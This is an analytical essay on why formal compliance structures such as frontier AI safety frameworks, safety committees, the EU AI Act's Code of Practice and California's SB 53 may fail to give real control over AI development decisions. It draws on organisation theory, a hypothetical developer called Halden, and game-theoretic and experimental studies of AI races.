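# Why formal compliance structures may not control AI development

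## What compliance-based governance assumes

Compliance-based governance of AI requires organisations to adopt set structures and procedures and to show that they have done so. Regulators have long governed banks, airlines and nuclear plants this way. In AI, the requirements fall mainly on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The requirements are meant to address severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Some come from legislation, and others began as voluntary promises by the companies.

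A formal structure is a written rule, office, committee, board power or procedure meant to govern decisions. Effective control is the ability to change, delay or stop a development or release decision over the objections of those who want it to go ahead. The objections are the most important part of this definition, because only a disagreement shows whether a structure has control. A record of twenty approvals in a row could come from a safety committee that had control throughout and found nothing wrong, or from one that never had control.

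Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, says compliance-based models assume that formal structures ensure control. Frimpong objects that the authority of oversight varies with institutional conditions and competitive pressure. Institutional conditions are the ownership, reporting lines, enforcement, liability and outside scrutiny that determine how much force a rule has. Competitive pressure is what a company expects to lose to rivals by delaying or restricting a system.

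### The structures in use

A board of directors governs most of these companies, and some have added another body beside or beneath it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council as governing bodies that could take safety findings into account in their decisions. Internal committees and safety teams do the more routine work of reviewing test results before a release.

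Those bodies usually apply a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. A typical framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, lists the safeguards required once a model crosses each threshold, and describes who is responsible for what. Many also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop development or release if a model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards.

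Audits and public reports are supposed to let outsiders see whether any of this happens. When companies release models, they publish reports that include summaries of the tests they ran. A third-party compliance review goes further by having an outsider check whether the company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by the time Homewood and colleagues wrote.

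### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). According to *Article 55*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, these developers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the European Commission body that enforces the Act), and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

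These duties are broad, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other adequate means. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy, and reassesses the framework at least once a year after its model reaches the market. The central promise is Measure 4.2, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code. Under that measure, a company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must then send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the determination, names the conditions that would invalidate the justification, and describes how the company reached its decision.

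The Code also covers how companies allocate responsibility for risk. The AI Office presumes that a larger signatory has done this properly if a board committee or independent body oversees risk, the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create, a different executive with no such business role monitors those risks, and someone supported by an internal audit function reports on whether the arrangements are adequate. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

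The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, obtain access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, although the AI Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million.

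California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a lighter law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, the law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal governance, and the risks of using a model internally before release. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Materially false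 statements about its compliance with the framework are unlawful, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in scope and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required annual independent audits. The governor vetoed that bill.

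SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches each of the ten topics but, unlike the other regime, lets the company choose the approach. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, a strict framework creates more legal exposure than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### From rule to lower risk

Both laws rely on four steps. A company adopts a rule, it builds a structure to carry the rule out, the structure changes decisions, and the changed decisions lower the risk. Few people would say outright that the first step guarantees the last. A California Assembly committee analysis came close when it described an earlier draft of SB 53 as treating transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". But the enacted law finds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking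 due care, so the legislators evidently did not think paperwork would be enough. Outsiders can check the documents that rules and committees produce, but it is harder to see whether decisions changed, and harder still to see whether the risk fell. People can therefore easily take evidence of the first two steps as a sign that the last two also happened.

A hypothetical company, Halden, plans to release a model on 1 June, and its managers expect a rival to launch the same week. Halden's framework bars the sale of any model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon until its safeguards withstand attack by skilled testers. A safety committee reviews the evidence. On 25 May the testers report that the model could give such help and that they broke its safeguards in three of forty attempts. If each step works as intended, the committee refuses to approve the release,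 the launch slips by a few weeks while engineers repair the safeguards, and fewer people get dangerous help.

The rule may fail first, because nobody at Halden wrote down how many successful attacks are too many, so three in forty can count as "withstanding". Stelling and colleagues found that most real frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, and under such a framework the rival's launch could make Halden's release permissible. Halden could also rewrite the rule. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, and the model would be on sale by then.

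Even when a rule is clear, the structure behind it may have little effect. For example, a committee might have two of its five seats empty, its testers might report to the head of product, and its members might see only a one-page summary. It may also be unclear whether the committee decides or only advises. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does.

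The third link can fail even when everyone does their job. Halden's committee could have all its members, read the full results and object in writing, and the chief executive could still release the model on 1 June. Halden would have followed every procedure and made the same decision it would have made without a committee. Frimpong calls oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions "ethics suppression". An outside review may not help either. Homewood and colleagues include delaying nothing among the possible responses to a finding of noncompliance, and they place that option in their "minimalist" package. Under that package, a company could commission a review, fail it, and launch on schedule.

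The EU Code would make it harder for Halden's chief executive to proceed, because the company would first have to determine that the risk was acceptable. But Halden would make that determination itself. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The Commission can force a withdrawal once the model is on the market.

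Finally, Halden might postpone the launch without reducing any risk. Its tests checked whether the model could help with biological weapons, but the model's most dangerous capability may be hacking. During the delay, its engineers may keep using the model internally, or its customers may switch to the rival's product, which has weaker safeguards. Halden could pass what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, but fail an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk.

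### Four conditions of control

Whether the third link holds depends largely on the position of the people who are supposed to say no. Four conditions will serve as the yardstick throughout:

- **Authority** to stop. At Halden, a refusal by the committee would bind the chief executive.
- **Independence** from those under review. The managers who want the launch could not dismiss the committee's members or set their pay.
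- **Access** to the facts. The committee would see the raw results and could question the testers.
- **Time** to use them. A week before a fixed launch date is probably too little.

This list condenses criteria that recur in the literature under various names, though no single author gives it. Frimpong writes about authority, timing and the ability to escalate a concern. Homewood and colleagues organise their proposal around who reviews, what information the reviewer gets, how the findings affect releases, and when reviews happen. Stelling and colleagues looked for veto rights, a dedicated risk executive and internal audit. The EU Code defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and includes access to information among the resources that risk staff should have.

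These four conditions are a condensed list. They leave out the skill of the overseers, as well as what Frimpong calls fragmented responsibility, where engineering, legal and policy teams each handle part of the problem. They still distinguish the two laws fairly well. The Code helps with some of the conditions, particularly independence and access, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance practices but not to give anyone the power to stop a release.

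### The case for formal structures

The best argument for formal structures is that without them there is no standard to hold a company to, and this is true even if they don't work smoothly. If Halden had no rule, the argument on 25 May would be about whether three failures in forty are worrying, and the most senior person would win it. The rule lets an objector ask which clause permits the release, and someone has to answer.

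Compliance also creates records that would let a court or regulator work out, after an accident, who knew what. Signatories to the EU Code document the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. They keep technical documentation for at least ten years and incident records for at least five. They also assign specific responsibilities, which makes it harder for everyone to claim afterwards that another department was responsible.

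SB 53 protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. It also protects those who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, which includes breaking its own framework. An employee at Halden would therefore need only good reason to think that the company skipped a step it had promised to take, and would not have to show that the model is dangerous, which might take months of research. If the company punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protection covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

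Compliance structures may also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. They add that published reviews could ease competitive pressure by giving each company some evidence that its rivals were taking precautions too. Both effects are plausible in AI, though the research behind the first comes from other fields. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported in February, a month after SB 53 took effect, that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought it too soon to judge its effectiveness.

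### Useless, insufficient or conditional

Arguments about formal structures tend to conflate claims of very different strength. Calling these structures useless means that decisions and risks would be the same without them. This is a bold general claim, and one well-documented case of a board or committee stopping something that management wanted would refute it.

Calling compliance structures insufficient is a much more modest claim, that a company can have them, and even comply with them, and still release a dangerous model. One failure is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone denies it. The EU Code's opening objectives include a legal version of the claim, that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

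The conditional claim is that structures control decisions in some circumstances but not in others. Frimpong makes a claim of this kind, since he allows that some organisations keep strong ethical authority under competitive pressure. It is the most useful of these claims and also the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing companies, or periods in one company, where the structures were similar and the conditions differed. Someone who thinks structures are merely insufficient will want more of them, such as a second committee to oversee the first. On the conditional view, a second committee with the same reporting line would probably fail in the same way, so the company should change the reporting line instead. A scandal at a company with an impressive safety framework does not show which position is right, because it is consistent with all of them.

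## Organisation theory: why rules and practice come apart

Halden's committee could fail without anyone at Halden wanting it to. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations, mostly schools, hospitals and large firms, set up offices and procedures that have little to do with their work. The classic studies predate modern AI, but their explanations of why practice departs from rules don't assume bad faith, and different explanations suggest different remedies.

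### Structures adopted for legitimacy

Most of this research goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which begins with a conflict between field research and the theories of the time. Field researchers kept finding organisations in which people often broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. Yet the theories held that formal structures had spread because they coordinated complicated work better than anything else. If formal structures often don't control the work, there must be another reason they are so common.

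Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep formal structures because the structures give them legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a responsible organisation looks like, and laws, courts, insurers and professions back those beliefs up. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, which may well be true, because people take a structure for granted as the proper way to pursue some purpose without checking how it affects results. A company without safety rules looks negligent, and no-smoking signs protect it from that charge whether or not anyone enforces them. Even if nobody reads a company's economic forecasts, its managers can use them to show that they followed a prudent procedure if a plan fails. Organisations with the expected structures find it easier to get loans, donations and staff, so they tend to survive even if the structures do nothing to improve the work.

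The structures then interfere with the organisation's work. General rules don't fit every case, so an official curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular class. The expected structures also cost money, and different outsiders expect incompatible ones. An organisation could refuse to adopt them, but it would lose support. It could admit that they don't fit its work, or promise to reform them, but either would discredit its current structures.

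Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations in this position usually keep their formal structure separate from the actual work. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't inspect it closely. Goals become vague and are defined by activities rather than results. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff solve practical problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules they officially follow.

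A serious inspection would expose all this and imply that colleagues might not be doing their jobs, which is bad for morale. Organisations therefore keep inspection to a minimum and make it ceremonial. An inspector confirms that a licensed professional was present but doesn't ask how the work turned out. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this gives them a more stable relationship with the organisation than real checking would.

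Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith in such organisations was mostly real, and that committed staff worked hard behind the scenes to make things run. People who cite this article to show that compliance is a sham therefore go further than Meyer and Rowan did. The article also takes no position on whether such organisations serve society well overall.

They expected the gap between rules and practice to be widest in organisations whose output is hard to judge, such as schools and research units, because these depend more on appearing to be properly run. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. An AI company seems to have both kinds of output. Its customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, but almost none of them will ever test whether it would help someone make a pathogen, and poor safeguards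 may go years without causing a disaster. On this theory, the same managers could run the product side tightly and the safety side loosely.

That is an extrapolation from an article that argues mainly from examples and doesn't test its claims. Later research also complicates the argument. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were deliberate, while others emerged without being planned. Outside pressure alone therefore doesn't determine what a company will do, and two AI companies with nearly identical safety frameworks may behave quite differently.

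### Rules nobody follows and rules that miss their purpose

One simple form of decoupling is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible form of a requirement without changing the decisions it was meant to change. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many announced plans to buy back their own shares. In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed these plans over six years. Some firms carried them out, while others adopted them formally but invested the money as they would have anyway.

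Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that attention to the gap between policy and practice has distracted researchers from a more common and consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what a rule requires but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. They link it to growing pressure on organisations to do what they announce. Because it is unclear whether the activity works, organisations monitor it more and more. Their internal structures also grow more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals.

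*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014), a study of voluntary sustainability standards, finds the gap between means and ends most likely where practices, causes and performance are all hard to understand. Frontier AI fits that description well. A company can run every test its framework lists without its own engineers knowing how much the tests reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

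Which kind of gap a company has depends partly on how its rule is worded. Suppose Halden sells a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons. The sale breaks Halden's rule if it promised never to sell such a model, but not if it promised only that a committee would review the evidence before each sale, and the committee did so. The danger is the same in both cases, but the second is a means–ends gap rather than a breach. Under SB 53 the second wording is also safer for the company, and a compliance review would find nothing wrong with the sale.

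### Courts and auditors

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations' compliance structures often shape the law, even though judges can look past structures that exist only on paper. She mainly studied employment discrimination. Civil rights law banned discrimination by American employers but gave little detail about what compliance involved, so employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm as good practice. Over time, judges came to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

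Meyer and Rowan had similarly written in 1977 that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules. They mentioned car makers' efforts to influence the legal standards for an adequate car.

The early stages of Edelman's process are recognisable in AI. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, and the EU Code already treats certain committees and officers as a sign that a company has allocated responsibility properly. The last stage has not appeared so far, since enforcement is new in both places and Edelman was describing decades of litigation. Deference to structures is also reasonable when they are a good indication of how a company behaves, so her argument is strongest where nobody has checked whether they are.

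Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) and *Organised Uncertainty* (2007) that the spread of auditing changes what organisations pay attention to. Auditors need records, categories and evidence that someone else can check, so organisations produce more of these and gradually direct their efforts towards what they can document and defend, even if the risk lies elsewhere.

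At Halden, the biological-weapons test gave a clear result: three of forty attacks succeeded. An engineer suspects that the model is also unusually good at hacking, but there is no agreed test for this, so the suspicion isn't recorded in the file. If auditors praise the committee for complete files, its members will probably spend another afternoon on the three attacks and no time on the suspicion. Writing a hacking test would help, but the same problem would return with the next concern that has no test. Power's point also has to be weighed against research, cited by Homewood and colleagues, in which people did better work when they expected an audit.

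### When added governance reduces control

In all these accounts, a useless structure at worst wastes money and gives false comfort. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the bolder claim that adding governance can reduce control. He distinguishes governance formalisation, the committees, policies and roles that outsiders can see, from governance control, an organisation's actual ability to change or stop its AI systems. He hypothesises that regulatory pressure can increase formalisation while reducing control.

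He proposes four mechanisms, which are easiest to see in a bank that uses AI to approve loans:

- **Fragmented authority.** Engineers run the system, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers handle liability, another team oversees the data, and operational managers act on the results. Nobody clearly owns the decision to switch it off.
- **Symbolic expansion.** The bank sets up an ethics committee with no veto, because regulators and investors can see a committee more easily than they can see control.
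- **Control passing to vendors.** The bank bought its model from a supplier, which updates it in ways that the bank can't fully observe. The bank still answers for the loans. Frimpong thinks regulation can deepen this dependence, because firms buy in compliance tools as well.
- **Paralysis.** When the system starts to misbehave, several offices have a duty to look into it. Each worries about liability and is unsure of its powers, so they wait for one another.

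Frimpong also distinguishes this argument, which is about where the authority to act ends up, from Power's, which is about the knowledge that audits and risk procedures produce.

The chance of stopping a dangerous system depends heavily on whether all the offices must agree to stop it or any one of them can. Suppose five offices review the system and each has an independent 80% chance of concluding that it must stop. If all five must agree, the chance that it stops is 0.8^5, or about 33%, compared with 80% for one office acting alone. If any one of them can stop it, the chance is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 99.9%. Real offices share information and bosses, so their judgements aren't independent and both figures are too extreme, but requiring agreement still makes a stop less likely. Inversion is therefore most plausible for systems already in use that keep running until everyone agrees to halt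 them. It is much less plausible for a release review in which every office has to sign, because any one of them can block the release.

The hypothesis remains untested. Frimpong calls his six propositions exploratory and asks other researchers to test them. The version of *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* posted on 4 August 2026 is marked as not peer-reviewed. He suggests observable signs for each proposition, which is more than many conceptual papers offer, but some of these signs come close to assuming the conclusion. For example, the fifth proposition is that organisations with a lot of formal governance and little concentrated authority are more likely to experience inversion, but his list of signs of inversion includes those same two features.

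Frimpong's empirical support is his earlier mapping, with Botchey, of AI governance roles, many of which he says are advisory and poorly resourced. That suggests the roles are weak, but it doesn't show that regulation weakened them. Even a correlation between the two would be hard to interpret, because large and complicated organisations attract more regulation and are also harder to control. A better test would compare how long the same organisations take to halt a system before and after a new rule comes in.

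A further limitation is that Frimpong writes mainly about banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies, most of which use AI that someone else built. A frontier developer can retrain or withdraw its own model, so the vendor mechanism hardly applies to it, although it may depend on others for computing power or testing. In the bank's case, the vendor that gains control may well be a frontier developer. If Frimpong is right about banks, it matters even more whether developers' own structures work, but the paper offers no direct evidence on this.

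Frimpong wants regulators to ask whether anyone in an organisation has concentrated authority, technical access and the power to suspend a system. These criteria largely overlap with the four conditions of control.

### One committee, five predictions

Suppose a researcher watches Halden's safety committee for two years. The committee reviews twenty releases in that time, and halfway through, a new law adds a legal review and an ethics review. The theories lead to different expectations.

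| Theory | What the researcher should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure for legitimacy | The committee resembles those of rival companies and meets on schedule, but it gets thin summaries, and launch dates don't move when it objects. | Managers hand over raw results without a struggle, and objections regularly delay launches that they wanted. |
| Means–ends gap | Halden obeys the committee, but the models it clears are no safer than comparable models that nobody reviewed. The committee responds by adding procedures. | Reviewed models cause clearly fewer serious incidents. |
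| Structure as legal proof | After an accident, a court treats the committee's existence as a sign of due care. | The court asks what the committee did with the evidence, and gives Halden no credit for merely having one. |
| Auditability | Concerns that come with a number or a form crowd out those without. | The committee holds up a release over a worry that no auditor would have checked. |
| Governance inversion | After the new law, Halden takes longer to halt a misbehaving model, and fewer people know who can do it. | The time to halt a model stays the same or falls. |

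These theories are compatible, and all five could be true of one company. They differ most clearly over the effect of the new law. If the committee was always ceremonial, two more ceremonial reviews should barely change Halden's ability to stop a model, but if Frimpong is right, they should weaken it. Having staff practise shutting down a model before and after the law takes effect would give the researcher some evidence about which is right.

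The means–ends prediction is much harder to check, because serious incidents are rare. If one unreviewed release in a hundred led to a serious incident, there would be no serious incidents in twenty such releases about 82% of the time. If a committee halved the risk, that figure would rise to about 90%. Someone who watched Halden for two years could hardly tell whether its committee halved the risk or did nothing.

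A different problem with the legitimacy theory is that a determined supporter can explain away almost any evidence against it. If the committee refuses a release, the supporter could say that the refusal was staged and that nobody cared about the product. To avoid this, the researcher would have to decide in advance which refusals count against the theory, such as those that cost Halden at least a month of expected sales.

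### How a symbolic structure can gain force

Formal structures adopted for show can later come to govern practice. Tim Hallett, an American sociologist, reported a case in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), which drew on two years of observation in an urban elementary school. Schools were Meyer and Rowan's favourite example of loose connection between policy and practice, and accountability was the kind of ideal that a school could honour only on paper. In Hallett's school, however, the accountability policy changed how people worked. He calls this recoupling, which means that practice becomes tied to a rule people had kept separate from it. Carrigan (2020), in *Inhabited institutionalism*, describes how teachers and administrators brought their everyday work into line with the policy, and stresses that their dealings with one another shaped how this happened. The teachers called the result "turmoil".

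Something similar could happen at Halden. Suppose it created the committee to reassure investors and appointed a respected scientist to chair it. She reads the charter, finds that it entitles her to the test results, and asks for them. The chief executive would rather not hand them over, but investors trust the committee because of her reputation, so her resignation would be embarrassing. A company that sets up a committee for show may therefore be giving someone real leverage. This fits Meyer and Rowan's observation that a unit gains internal power when it scores well on outsiders' measures, even ceremonial ones.

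An outsider could easily mistake a performance for recoupling, though. Duncan and Everitt studied school principals who had to evaluate teachers under a state mandate. To spare the teachers stress, principals often allowed or even helped them to put on a "dog and pony show", in which they followed district policy only for the observed lesson. An inspector who visited only on evaluation days would have concluded that practice now matched policy. Similarly, Halden's committee might rigorously review a flagship model that journalists and regulators are watching, then approve an update to it three weeks later with little scrutiny.

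These studies suggest some conditions for recoupling, though they don't provide a tested list. Someone inside has to want the rule enforced and have enough standing to keep pressing after the first argument. Outsiders need to see ordinary conduct as well as what has been prepared for them. The cause of the gap matters too. Crilly and colleagues' distinction between deliberate and unplanned gaps implies that better coordination might be enough where divisions have merely drifted apart, but that managers who are faking compliance will probably stop only if they are penalised for it. SB 53 sets a modest penalty of this kind for materially false statements.

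Even full recoupling only makes practice match policy. If Halden's framework sets its danger threshold too high, a committee that applies it faithfully will approve dangerous models. Hallett also studied only one school, and Meyer and Rowan describe American school districts as near-monopolies, protected by compulsory attendance laws. Such a school can go through a year or two of turmoil and keep most of its pupils. When the chair asks for the test results, Halden's managers know that customers could switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

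## Models of competition: when keeping a rule stops paying

If customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon, a safety rule that delays a launch costs the company money. Game theorists study this problem by modeling simplified races in which each player chooses how careful to be. A good model can show which features of a race make careful companies lose, though no model can predict what Halden will do.

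### A race in which safety costs speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. When µ is large, capability affects the outcome more than skipping precautions does.

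Only the winner's safety level, s, affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

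Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

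s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how dangerous its own victory would be.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

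| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as expected, but knowledge surprisingly does too. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions because it has little other chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one that is a full point ahead takes every precaution. A team with the same values can therefore be careful or reckless, depending on how close its nearest rival is.

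Adding teams can even reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

The result about knowledge is not an argument against transparency laws, because teams in the model learn about each other's capability, whereas the Californian and European rules are mostly about precautions. The teams also can't make agreements that they would need to monitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh also found that racing can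 go on indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. The effect of more competitors seems more robust, since splitting an industry into more firms also shifts resources towards speed in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

The teams in Armstrong's model have no safety framework, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both promise to keep s at 0.9. If both keep the promise, each can expect a payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.25 in the unrestrained race. But each could expect an even higher payoff by secretly lowering its own safety while the other stays at 0.9.

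### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were writing about their own industry. They consider two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or not, and ask when it is rational for one of them to be responsible without knowing what the other will do. If p is its estimate of the chance that its rival will be responsible, it should be responsible when

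p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D.

A company's payoff is A if both companies are responsible, B if only it is, C if only its rival is, and D if neither is. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if the companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from joint restraint (a higher A), lose less when a rival exploits them (a higher B), gain less from exploiting a rival (a lower C), or suffer more when everyone cuts corners (a lower D).

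Suppose, for illustration, that A = 8, B = 0, C = 10 and D = 2. Being responsible is then worth 8p to Halden and being irresponsible is worth 8p + 2, so Halden does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose customers would leave a company if it alone cut corners, so that C falls to 7. Halden then does better by being responsible if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The reassurance that Homewood and colleagues hoped published compliance reviews would provide would help in the second case but not in the first, where Halden would exploit a careful rival.

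Cooperation is harder between close competitors, according to Askell and colleagues, because a company nearly level with its rival has more to gain from a small dishonest advantage. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly but don't race to the bottom on safety, and they think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers hold drug companies responsible for more of the harm they cause. They also think one-off games like this one probably make cooperation look too difficult, since companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats.

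Some writers deny that racing is in anyone's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing raises various risks and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these writers are right, C and D are lower than the racers believe. But companies act on the payoffs they expect, so a mistaken belief that racing benefits them could still give them an incentive to drop a safety rule.

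### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how paid online volunteers behave in a simulated AI race. The game resembles *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which careful players pay a cost and move more slowly. Each volunteer played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

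From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even in the riskiest group, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe each finished with 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, would take the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units.

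The main analysis covered 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often in a direct comparison, but the researchers added that group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities.

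The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, which gave the paper its title. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and a simpler version shows a weak effect in the opposite direction. Even the effect of the rival's last move shrinks by more than half and falls just short of statistical significance in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. That analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. Without that adjustment, a pair that turned reckless early for any reason can look like two people copying each other round by round.

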